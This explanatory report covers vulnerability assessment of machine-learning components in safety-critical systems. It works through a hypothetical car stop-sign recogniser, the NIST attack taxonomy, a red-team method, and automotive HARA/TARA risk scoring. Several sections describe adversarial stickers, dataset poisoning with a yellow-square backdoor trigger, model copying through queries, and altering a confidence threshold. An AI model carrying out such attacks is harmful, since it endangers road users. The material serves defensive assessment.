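# Assessing the Security Vulnerabilities of Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Software

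## What a vulnerability assessment of a learned component examines

A learned component is part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Carmakers use such components to recognise signs and pedestrians, hospitals use them to read scans, and industrial plants use them to predict machine failures. Where a wrong output can injure someone, the system's owner needs to know how often the component errs and whether someone could deliberately cause errors. A vulnerability is a property of a system that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. In a vulnerability assessment, the assessor searches systematically for such properties, tries to exploit them, works out the consequences for people who depend on the system, and reports the findings with advice on repair.

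### A stop-sign recogniser

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a car has a camera behind the windscreen that records thirty images a second. A neural network, which is a large set of stored numbers arranged in layers, uses plain arithmetic to turn each image into the position of any stop sign and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score stays above 0.8 for five images in a row, a few lines of hand-written code send a "stop sign ahead" message to the driver-assistance system. That system sounds a warning and brakes if the driver does nothing. The driver remains responsible for the car but may well come to rely on the system.

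The network comes from a supplier, which trained it on labelled road photographs from its own test cars and from a public dataset that anyone can contribute to. The supplier delivers the trained model as a file, which the carmaker installs in the car's computer. Every three months the supplier retrains the model with new photographs, including some that customers' cars send back, and the carmaker distributes the new file over the mobile network. Contributors to the public dataset, the supplier's staff, the carmaker's update team and car owners can therefore influence what the recogniser does.

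A code scanner would find little here. Scanners look for known patterns of error in written instructions, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The instructions that run a neural network are short and general. They multiply the inputs by stored numbers, add up the results, apply a simple function and pass the answer to the next layer. Much the same instructions would run a network that looks for tumours. What the recogniser learned is in the stored numbers, its parameters. Nobody wrote these, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will output for a given picture. If two versions of the recogniser had identical code, but one had learned to ignore any stop sign with a yellow square on it, the scanner would return the same report for both.

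Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) say in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that learned models are often black boxes for this reason. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre concerned mainly with national security. They conclude that good testing practice will sometimes favour a simpler model, if it still does the job, because assessors can examine it more easily.

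### Vulnerability, threat, hazard and risk

Assessors distinguish between vulnerabilities, threats and hazards. The recogniser has a *vulnerability* if a certain pattern of stickers on a stop sign pushes its confidence score below 0.8. The *threat* is that somebody, such as a vandal or an extortionist, might exploit it. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. Here, it is the car approaching a junction at speed without warning the driver or braking, while the driver relies on it to do both. A vulnerability need not lead to a hazard. If the car also had a reliable map of stop signs, it would still brake even if the stickers fooled the recogniser.

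*Risk* combines these elements. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a measure of how far a potential event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends heavily on the use. For example, the same stickers pose a small risk in a car park and a much larger one at a fast rural crossroads.

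Mud, low sun or an overhanging branch can also hide a stop sign, leaving the car in the same hazardous state as the stickers would. An engineer can estimate how often mud causes a miss by sending out a fleet of test cars. Attacks have no such stable frequency, because an attacker searches for a pattern that works, however rarely it would occur by chance, and repeats it once found. The car industry therefore uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to rate accidental hazards, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate deliberate attacks.

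Assessors can choose how far a security assessment covers accidental failures. Vassilev and colleagues leave out design flaws such as plain inaccuracy, which fall outside the research literature they set out to organise. Smith and colleagues centre their method on performance under ordinary and novel conditions. The wider scope seems better for a function that brakes a car, because if a recogniser's score already hovers around 0.8 at dusk, an attacker probably needs to do very little to make it fail.

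### The main attacks and how NIST sorts them

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2 E2025) gives assessors a common vocabulary for writing a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It separates predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative ones, which produce content such as text. The stop-sign recogniser is predictive. Within each group, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the life-cycle stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

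An attacker may aim to make a predictive system unavailable (an availability breakdown), make it give outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or extract information from it (a privacy compromise). The attacker's capabilities may include control over the training data, the model, the inputs it receives in use, or the source code, and the ability to submit queries. The taxonomy also lists "label limit" for an attacker who can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker has only its inputs and outputs, and cases in between are called grey-box. Each class of attack has an identifier, so that two assessors can record the same finding under the same number.

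An *adversarial input* is an input that somebody has altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. NIST lists this attack as evasion (NISTAML.022). It takes place after deployment, and its goal is an integrity violation. The attacker needs control over what the model receives, which can be gained by putting a few printed stickers on a road sign, for example. An attacker with white-box knowledge can calculate the alteration from the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker has to find it by trying inputs and watching the outputs.

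*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker aims to damage either the model's availability, so that a sign recogniser fails everywhere, or its integrity, so that it fails on chosen signs. A *backdoor* is an integrity attack that gives the model a hidden behaviour, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker could upload photographs of stop signs with a yellow square to the public dataset, label them as speed limits, wait for the supplier to retrain, and then stick a yellow square on a real sign. This attack requires control of both the training data and the later input, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other kind of attack. It can work without any knowledge of the model's parameters.

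*Model extraction* is copying a model's parameters or behaviour through queries, leaked signals or access to the device. It happens after deployment. NIST classes it as a privacy attack, a category that covers confidential information about the model as well as about the people in its training data. The attacker usually starts with black-box access. For the recogniser, anyone who buys a car can hold as many pictures as they like in front of the camera and note when the warning sounds. The attacker can then use the resulting copy, called a surrogate model, to prepare other attacks.

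The threat model for any system that brakes should include energy-latency attacks, a less familiar type of attack that uses inputs to make a model run slowly or use more power. Vassilev and colleagues class them as availability attacks that need only black-box access. A correct output that arrives late can do as much damage as a wrong one, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second.

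White-box attacks assume access to the supplier's files, which few attackers have. Vassilev and colleagues concede that these attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Their definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence in place. Keeping the model's details secret is weak protection if a patient customer can copy the model.

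NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), shares five authors with the 2025 edition and keeps its arrangement by life-cycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning programs in which a model plans and carries out actions by itself, and adds an index of such attacks. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, a change President Trump ordered federal agencies to make in September, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026. The new emphasis matters little for a component that only labels images, so an assessor can go on using the 2025 edition, which has the advantage of being final.

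### Subverting a component without adversarial mathematics

Vassilev and colleagues note that many AI systems are open both to attacks on the learning and to ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around it, but they leave the latter to existing security taxonomies. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but an assessor should not copy this boundary without thinking, because an attacker will use whichever way in is easiest.

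Anyone who can write to the recogniser's configuration file can defeat it. The rule that triggers the warning compares the confidence score with 0.8. If an attacker changes that number to 0.9999, the car will hardly ever brake for a sign, even though the network itself is unchanged and would still pass laboratory tests of its accuracy. Smith and colleagues list such thresholds among the settings to check, along with those that decide when a model retrains, and note that they may be stored in files or in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program).

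The model file is another target. Most systems load a saved model when they start rather than training a new one. An intruder can replace the whole file, perhaps with an older version that performed badly at night, or alter only part of it. The intruder can instead change the data, either when the camera image passes to the network or when the supplier collects photographs for the next round of training. In the manuscript version of the same paper, Smith and colleagues add the overwriting of database entries. The software libraries that run the network may also have published flaws, and a conventional scanner is useful here.

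All these routes require access to the car's computer, the update server or the supplier's network, which is harder to get than stickers. But the attacker gains more, because stickers affect one junction, while a false model on the update server reaches every car that downloads it. Digital signatures on update files are a familiar defence, but they help only if they cover the configuration as well as the model. An unprotected configuration file could also be missed in testing. A conventional security tester might find that the file can be changed but think little of it because it holds only a few numbers, while a machine-learning specialist would know what the numbers do but might never check the file's permissions.

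### The Sandia method

Smith and colleagues try to combine those two kinds of expertise. They adapt a standard red-team exercise, in which a team plays the attacker, to systems with a learned component. They assume that somebody is also doing a full security assessment of the system, and they address only issues that concern the learned component. The exercise has eight steps, and the team may return to any of them if it finds a gap.

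The team and its client first set the scope by agreeing on what the system is for, how the learned component contributes to that, which attackers to consider and what the team is allowed to do. The recogniser is there to make the car stop where it should, so an attack that makes it report a stop sign on an advertising hoarding is in scope, because sudden braking is also dangerous. An attack that reveals which city the training photographs came from might not be. The threat model could include a vandal with stickers, a contributor to the public dataset and an intruder on the update server.

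The assessment team needs specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it, and they must understand the domain and the system. They should also be independent of the system's developers and operators because, according to Smith and colleagues, assessors who deliver bad news to coworkers may damage their own careers or working relationships. In the example, this would rule out the supplier's engineers and the carmaker's own driver-assistance department.

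In the third step, the team gathers information from documents, public sources and interviews with the developers, who know undocumented details. It looks especially for published attacks on the same type of model. It then searches the system for every point at which somebody could affect the component. For the recogniser, these include the camera, the code that rescales each image, the model file, the configuration, the message to the brakes and the store of photographs for retraining. Sometimes the client has not fully disclosed the learned component, and the team has to discover it. The team may be able to identify it from the libraries that a program loads.

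In the fifth step, the team uses this map to list suspected weaknesses and plan how to test each one. In the sixth, it carries out the plans and records the effect on the model separately from the effect on the components that use its output. These effects can differ a good deal. A sticker that cuts the confidence score to 0.6 in a single image is a successful attack on the network, but the car will still brake if the next five images score above 0.8.

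Impact analysis, the seventh step, explains what the results mean for the application, such as whether the car would have stopped late or not at all. It also considers how severe that is for the whole system and which mitigations would help. The final report then gives recommendations and describes the findings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. It must also record what the team could not assess because it lacked access or resources, and what risk remains as a result. This record is easy to omit, but without it readers may assume that the team tested those parts and found no problems.

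Testing follows three lines of inquiry. One is the *supporting infrastructure*. The team traces the data from the sensor to the final action and tests each hand-over for the swapped files and altered settings described above.

To assess *performance*, the team checks whether the component works as intended and whether anyone understands its limits. It inspects the training and evaluation data, compares them with data from the place of use, reviews the source code and, if possible, independently retrains and re-evaluates the model. Smith and colleagues want separate results for subgroups that matter to the intended use or that the dataset may underrepresent, which for the recogniser might include signs at night or in snow. They also want the team to examine how the developers chose each threshold and whether conditions have changed since the training data were collected. These checks don't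 presuppose an attacker, but they are relevant to attacks because a model can be highly confident when it is wrong, and an attacker can exploit that.

The *adversarial attack* line covers evasion, poisoning, stealing and misuse. Misuse means using a model for a malicious purpose, such as faking video, and hardly applies to a stop-sign recogniser. The team selects and ranks attacks based on the threat model and the access it gives an attacker. Smith and colleagues judge that proposed defences have had limited success, so a team should not skip an attack just because a defence is in place.

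A team's progress on each line depends on the resources it receives. Smith and colleagues rate fourteen resources by how much each line needs them. "Low" means the resource is optional, and "medium" means it is useful. "High" means the team needs it but can find another way, generally at extra cost. "Critical" means the team cannot complete the line satisfactorily without it.

| Resource | Supporting infrastructure | Performance | Adversarial attack |
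|---|---|---|---|
| **From development** | | | |
| Documentation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Machine-learning developer | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Data source code | Medium | High | High |
| Training data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Evaluation data | Low | Critical | Critical |
| Machine-learning source code | Medium | Critical | High |
| Trained model | Medium | High | Critical |
| **From deployment** | | | |
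| System inputs | High | Medium | Medium |
| Data processing | High | High | Medium |
| Data storage | High | High | High |
| System components | Critical | Low | Low |
| Operational environment | Critical | Low | Low |
| Deployed learned component | Critical | High | High |
| End users | Low | Medium | Medium |

The critical entries for the infrastructure line all come from deployment, while those for the other two lines all come from development. In the example, the carmaker has the car, its computer and the installed component, so it can examine the infrastructure thoroughly. The supplier has the photographs and the training code needed for the other two lines. Unless the purchase contract gives the carmaker's assessors access to them, those two lines will end in a list of things the team could not check. The team may substitute proxies, such as a similar dataset or a replica of the system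 in a software container, but it then tests something slightly different from the recogniser in the car.

Smith and colleagues rate training data as critical to the adversarial line, even though a black-box attacker can manage without it, because an assessment must do more than find one successful attack. A team with only black-box access can demonstrate an attack that works, but if its attacks fail, it has learned much less, because a better-informed attacker might have succeeded. The team can also hardly look for poisoned photographs in a collection it has never seen. The ratings are practitioners' judgement rather than the result of an experiment, and Smith and colleagues offer the whole method as a starting point. For instance, they rate documentation no higher than medium on any line, where a safety engineer might well call it critical.

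### Four views of a sound assessment

Assessors disagree about which part of the work a team with limited time should prioritise. Some would extend the risk analysis that safety and security engineers already do by adding the learned component as another item with its own threats. Others hold that only a determined attempt to break the component, by people who know its defences, shows how weak it is. A more mathematical group wants certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. System-safety engineers prefer to start from the hazards of the whole car or plant and work back to the component outputs that could cause them.

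## Extending existing safety and security risk analysis

Carmakers already analyse every part of a car that could injure someone if it failed, and every computer in it that someone might attack. The most conservative way to assess a learned component is to apply the same analyses used for the brakes and the keyless entry. A carmaker that wants its stop-sign recogniser assessed this quarter can give the job to engineers it already employs, who know these methods, and its managers will know how to interpret the result.

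Regulators also accept the existing methods and often require them. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 155 requires a vehicle-level risk assessment for type approval, which is official permission to sell a model. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, provides the framework. A carmaker that invented its own method for neural networks would still have to produce this assessment.

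A common method also gives comparable results. Suppose the carmaker can afford to harden either the recogniser or the radio link to the key. To tell which poses the larger risk, it needs both rated on the same scale. In *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, Pickford, Attale and colleagues rated a varied set of demonstrated attacks on car hardware using the impact categories and feasibility factors of ISO/SAE 21434. If one scale can cover such different attacks, it may also cover attacks on the recogniser, such as stickers on a road sign.

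### Rating accidental hazards

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A team describes what a function should do, lists the ways it could malfunction and pairs each malfunction with a driving situation. The team then gives each pair three ratings. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, describes how often cars are in that driving situation. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, describes how hard it is for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

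The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the development and testing must be. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the ratings' digits gives the same result if none is zero. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

If the recogniser misses a stop sign at a fast crossroads, someone could die, so the severity is S3. Drivers meet stop signs on most journeys, which suggests an exposure of E4. Controllability is harder to settle. One team might choose C2 because the driver is responsible for the car and can see the sign, which gives ASIL C. Another might choose C3 because it expects drivers to stop paying attention after a year of faultless braking, which gives ASIL D.

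This calculation gives the same ASIL whether mud or stickers caused the recogniser to miss the sign, because exposure is based on how often the car meets a junction and doesn't account for attackers. The carmaker can therefore use HARA to judge how bad a miss would be, but needs another method to judge how easily someone could cause one.

### Rating deliberate attacks

That method is TARA, which ISO/SAE 21434 describes. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) sets out TARA's steps and notes that the standard specifies what to do but largely not how.

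The team first lists the *assets*, anything of value whose compromise could cause damage, and names the property of each that needs protection. One of the recogniser's assets is the stream of sign detections, whose integrity needs protection. Losing that integrity could lead to a collision at a junction, which is the *damage scenario*. A *threat scenario* is a way the property could be lost, such as someone causing the detections to omit a real sign. An *attack path* is a sequence of actions that carries out the threat scenario. There are at least three in this example: putting stickers on the sign, poisoning the public dataset and changing the confidence threshold in the configuration file.

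The team rates the *impact* of each damage scenario on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. It takes the safety rating from the severity scale of ISO 26262, so the S3 from the HARA becomes "severe". It then rates the *feasibility* of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.

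Finally, the team chooses a *treatment* for the risk. The carmaker could avoid the risk by dropping the braking function, reduce it by adding a map of stop signs, share it with the supplier or an insurer, or retain it and record why.

Breier and Hou insist that an attack technique belongs in the attack path, not in the threat scenario. When researchers publish a new way to fool neural networks, the team adds an attack path and leaves the rest of the analysis alone, including threat scenarios such as "the car misses a real stop sign." This structure is one of the better arguments for treating a learned component as an ordinary item.

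### Scoring the sticker attack

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating feasibility. In the most detailed, the attack-potential method, the team scores five kinds of difficulty and adds up the points. The table gives the example points from the standard's Annex G, as Breier and Hou reproduce them, with one plausible scoring of the sticker attack.

| Factor | Levels and points | Sticker attack |
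|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Moderate: 4 |
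| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Standard: 0 |

These scores are for an attacker who has the supplier's model file, spends a few weeks calculating a pattern that works from several distances, prints it on an ordinary printer, and needs a few minutes alone with the sign. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The sticker attack therefore has low feasibility.

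In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 when its feasibility is very low, low, medium or high, respectively. The sticker attack has low feasibility, so its value is 3. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) puts two other combinations at the same level: major impact with medium feasibility, and moderate impact with high feasibility. The carmaker can use these values to compare the sticker attack with a different kind of attack, such as an easy one that locks owners out of their cars.

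Teams need to check which point table they are using. Abouelnaga and Jakobs also reproduce an older table from EVITA, a research project on in-car networks. It gives 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while Annex G gives 17. If the attack also needs an expert but is otherwise easy, it scores 16 with the EVITA table, which is medium feasibility, and 23 with Annex G, which is low.

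Comparison across industries is harder still. *Risk Assessment Graphs*, a 2023 paper on drawing such analyses as diagrams, describes the method in the railway specification CLC/TS 50701. The assessor rates exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 3, and the likelihood is their sum minus 1. The paper reports a trial on 21 use cases for future railways, so the method is workable. Suppose stickers could fool a train's camera that reads trackside signs. Anyone can reach the sign (exposure 3), but designing the stickers takes a lot of effort (vulnerability 1), so the likelihood is 3 out of 5. With the worst impact grade, the risk is "high", whereas the same attack on a car is rated in the middle of the scale used for cars.

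### A joint analysis of camera perception

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies HARA and TARA in parallel to the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images. Both analyses start from the same definition of the system. HARA then covers hazards and ends with safety goals, while TARA covers threats and ends with decisions on how to treat the risks. The car drives itself at least some of the time, so it depends more on its neural networks than the car in the stop-sign example.

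They organised the work around five known limitations of deep neural networks. Such networks can fail on unfamiliar data (poor generalisation), need a lot of computing power, are hard to explain, may produce physically impossible results such as floating pedestrians, and are not robust to small changes in the input. For each limitation, they asked what could go wrong by accident and how an attacker could exploit it. Some of their TARA ratings follow.

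| Threat | Feasibility and reason | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene adds malicious noise to the sensor data | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images uploaded to the training data poison the network | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of dataset integrity |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, training on attacked examples |
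| An object unlike the training data causes a failure | Medium: rare input | High | More varied data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Late output disrupts planning | Low: internal issue | Low | Acceptance with monitoring |

The joint analysis revealed connections that separate safety and security teams could miss. Small changes in an image can cause errors whether they occur by chance or an attacker makes them, so making the network less sensitive to them may help both teams. Both analyses also include slow processing, which can delay a reaction and which an attacker could provoke with flickering lights. However, Pavlitska and colleagues judged the security risk of implausible outputs to be greater than the safety risk.

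Some of the study's ratings are open to challenge. For example, it rates the feasibility of presenting an unfamiliar object as "medium" because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason in an analysis of accidents, but an attacker can make a rare object and leave it in the road. The study also excluded three assets that it considered unaffected by the networks' limitations: the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating models. These exclusions omit the altered confidence threshold, which may be the easiest way to disable the stop-sign recogniser. They also seem inconsistent with the study's treatment of poisoning, which it lists under the network's behaviour even though the attack enters through the training pipeline.

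Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, unsupported by incident data or a panel of experts. The dates in their overview of standards also need checking. They date ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, although ISO published it in December 2024, and the robustness report ISO/IEC TR 24029 to 2022, although their own reference list gives 2021.

### Checking the training pipeline

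HARA and TARA analyze the finished function. A process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which manufacturers have long used on production lines, examines how a product is made. A team asks what could go wrong at each step of the process. It rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three numbers to get a risk priority number.

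In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, mainly at the self-driving technology developer Torc Robotics, apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning. They treat training as a production line with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. Their ready-made template lists typical failures and known remedies for each step. For example, a team may overlook anomalies when validating data, and the remedy is to check automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates. Safety assessors are familiar with such tables and can read this one without knowing how to train a network.

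The analysis hardly covers attackers. The only attack-related failure it lists is a security breach during data import, and the concern is that sensitive data could be exposed. The remedies are encryption, access controls and logs. None of them would stop a contributor to the public dataset from planting the yellow-square backdoor, because that person has permission to upload.

A team could add a row for poisoning, but its ranking would then depend on a guess about occurrence. For example, the supplier might rate a shortage of night photographs at 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives a product of 144. Poisoned photographs might get a 10 for severity and a 9 for detection, since they are hard to spot. If the team rates occurrence at 1 because it has never seen a case, the product is 90 and poisoning ranks below the shortage. If the team rates it at 3, the product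 is 270 and poisoning ranks above the shortage. The supplier has no production record to help it choose between 1 and 3.

Some remedies in the template can also help attackers. Schmitt and colleagues recommend rolling back to an earlier version of the software if a new one causes problems, and using a feedback loop to collect data from the deployed model. Both are sensible for safety, but an intruder could use the rollback to restore a weaker model, and a car owner could use the feedback loop to poison the next round of training. A security engineer should therefore review the remedies as well as the failures. The template is still largely untested. Its designers call for a worked application to show its benefits and regard it as one part of a wider safety case.

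### Starting from the assets

Analysing known attacks one at a time takes a lot of effort because new ones appear every month. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) propose that a team first work out what each weakness in its system would let an attacker do to the learned component's assets, then look up which attacks need those abilities. When a new attack is published, the team can reuse its analysis of the weaknesses.

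They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, validation and monitoring criteria, validation and monitoring results, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model's design and training). Validation results are easy to forget, but an attacker can learn where to begin from a report that the recogniser struggles with signs in low sun.

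They also divide an attacker's abilities more finely than the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. They split confidentiality and integrity into four abilities each and leave availability whole, making nine in total. For confidentiality, an attacker may be able to read an asset completely, read part of it, infer something about it from its behaviour, or only observe when the system uses it. A car owner who copies the recogniser, for example, infers its parameters without reading them.

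An attacker's control usually weakens as it passes from one asset to another. A contributor to the public dataset can change their own photographs at will. By adding these to the dataset, they can influence the parameters but cannot set any of them to a chosen value. The contributor is therefore a credible attacker for any attack that needs only this influence, such as a backdoor. The method also suits the carmaker because it requires explicit, justified assumptions about bought-in parts that the carmaker cannot inspect, such as how far it trusts the supplier's choice of photographs.

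Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues try the method on a business system that retrieves company documents for a language model, where nobody gets hurt if an attack succeeds. The method identifies which attacks are possible, but a carmaker would still need HARA or TARA to decide which of them matter.

### What the standards ask about attacks

Standards bodies have begun to connect functional safety with machine learning but have so far said little about attackers. For road vehicles, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers the risk of unsafe behaviour from several causes, including inadequate outputs from a component. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it addresses poor robustness directly and recommends redundancy and robustness testing. Such tests may reveal that a recogniser is easy to attack, but they do not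 rate attackers, so a carmaker still needs ISO/SAE 21434 for that. On 10 February 2026 ISO moved the specification to the stage "to be revised", but the 2024 edition remains available.

Other industries can use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It describes the properties and risk factors of AI inside safety functions, and of conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled machines safe. It also discusses resilience to malicious inputs but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

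Its planned successor, TS 22440, will go further by including requirements, in its first part, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The British standards body BSI says one part of the series covers security with "general considerations" on how threats can affect safety, which suggests that assessors should not expect a procedure for testing attacks. The series is unfinished, and the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

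In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning, document how they will mitigate them, and verify that the mitigations work. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. Both documents add to a certification process that aircraft makers already follow, which fits the view that learned components belong in existing analysis.

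### Expert judgement and unsuitable factors

The main weakness of these methods is that the numbers come from people's opinions. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) found in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that six of TARA's seven steps depend on expert opinion. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who work for a consultancy that assesses such analyses, expect different experts to choose different levels and say that a counting system cannot remove that uncertainty. Breier and Hou cite complaints from within the car industry that attack-potential ratings are inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that the window of opportunity is especially confusing.

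For the sticker attack, ratings that would all look reasonable in a report can give risk values from 2 to 4. The attack's score of 21 is only two points above the medium band. The total falls to 17 or 18 if the team changes any one of the four non-zero factors to the next easier level, such as by assuming a proficient attacker instead of an expert, or a week instead of a month. Feasibility then becomes medium and the risk value rises from 3 to 4. Rating access to the sign as "difficult" would instead raise the total to 27 and lower the risk value to 2.

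Benyahya and colleagues propose an objectivity index to make the subjectivity visible. Experts rate their certainty, the extent of peer review, the use of measurable tools and their own impartiality from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of these ratings. The index might prompt a useful conversation, but the experts rate themselves, so an overconfident team would get a good score.

The feasibility factors are a separate problem, because their designers had conventional attacks in mind. *Elapsed time* covers finding a weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Someone who poisons the public dataset may need a week of work and then has to wait up to three months for the supplier to retrain. If the team counts the waiting, the attack gets 17 points for time. With 3 for expertise, 3 for restricted knowledge and nothing for access or equipment, it scores 23, which is low feasibility.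 If the team counts only the work, the attack scores 7, which is high feasibility, the rating Pavlitska and colleagues gave poisoning. The same attack therefore has a risk value of 3 if the team counts the waiting and 5 if it doesn't.

*Knowledge of the item* creates a similar difficulty. The sticker attack scored 7 points because the model file is confidential, but an attacker who can prepare the stickers on a copied model may not need the file. That possibility would call for a new rating. Without the 7 points, the total is 14 and feasibility is medium.

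The method has no factor for some features of attacks on machine learning. For example, a sticker may fool the recogniser on six approaches out of ten, depending on the light and the angle, but the team cannot record that success rate. The highest safety impact rating is also only "severe", so a sticker that endangers one junction gets the same impact rating as a backdoor that endangers every junction where someone puts up a yellow square.

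The two simpler feasibility methods in the standard cope no better. One looks only at the attacker's distance from the target: an attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent position medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The other borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to score flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

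Here V is the attack vector, C the attack's complexity, P the privileges the attacker needs and U any action required of the user. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556. Breier and Hou point out that E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and that any value up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility. Both methods thus rate the feasibility of every physical attack as very low, however easy the attack is. It isn't clear that the stickers are a physical attack, since the vandal touches the sign and never goes near the car. If the team classifies the vandal as "adjacent" instead, the distance method gives medium feasibility, and the risk value rises from 2 to 4.

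Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried measuring attacks on the machine learning in autonomous vehicles instead of relying on judgement. They could measure the extent of the damage and the attacker's effort, but they could not reduce the effort to a single value, so an assessor has to interpret four values separately. This makes the result awkward to use in any method that adds five factors together, and in numerical risk scores in general.

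### How defenders of the approach reply

Defenders of TARA can answer that judgement is unavoidable and that TARA at least records it. If one team scores the stickers at 21 and another at 14, a reader can see that they disagree about whether the attacker needs the model file, and someone can check. HARA also depends on judgement. Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop in which the experts' experience and cultural background influenced the results, yet nobody proposes abandoning HARA.

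Some evidence suggests that the choice of scheme matters less than the inputs. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the attack-potential method with HEAVENS, a simpler scheme, for all 256 combinations of four factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement between the methods, because HEAVENS has no factor for elapsed time, so the time was calculated from the other four factors. The comparison also didn't test whether experts would agree on the inputs.

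A stronger reply is that the standard's tables are only examples, so users can fix them. Benyahya and colleagues add a factor for how far the car drives itself. Others have combined TARA with STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the hazards of the whole system. The most useful fix comes from Breier and Hou, who met much the same problem with attacks on hardware. In their example, using an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check of its own software can be rated at any of the four feasibility levels. The rating depends on whether somebody has already published the method and on how much access the attacker has, not on how well the manufacturer built the computer.

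They therefore propose that a team assume no resistance to an attack until it has evidence. Until then, it rates the attack as if the attacker were following published instructions. It also treats the knowledge needed for the attack as public unless it can show that the attacker needs controlled information that cannot be recovered from a purchased unit. The amount of evidence required depends on the attack's impact and on whether it can affect more than one car. If the impact is severe and the attack can affect more than one car, the team accepts only test results from production-like hardware and software, not a supplier's description of its defences.

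Breier and Hou wrote these rules for hardware, but the rules apply quite well to the recogniser. Poisoning has a severe impact and affects every car that installs the model, so the carmaker would have to rate the attack as easy until the supplier produced test results.

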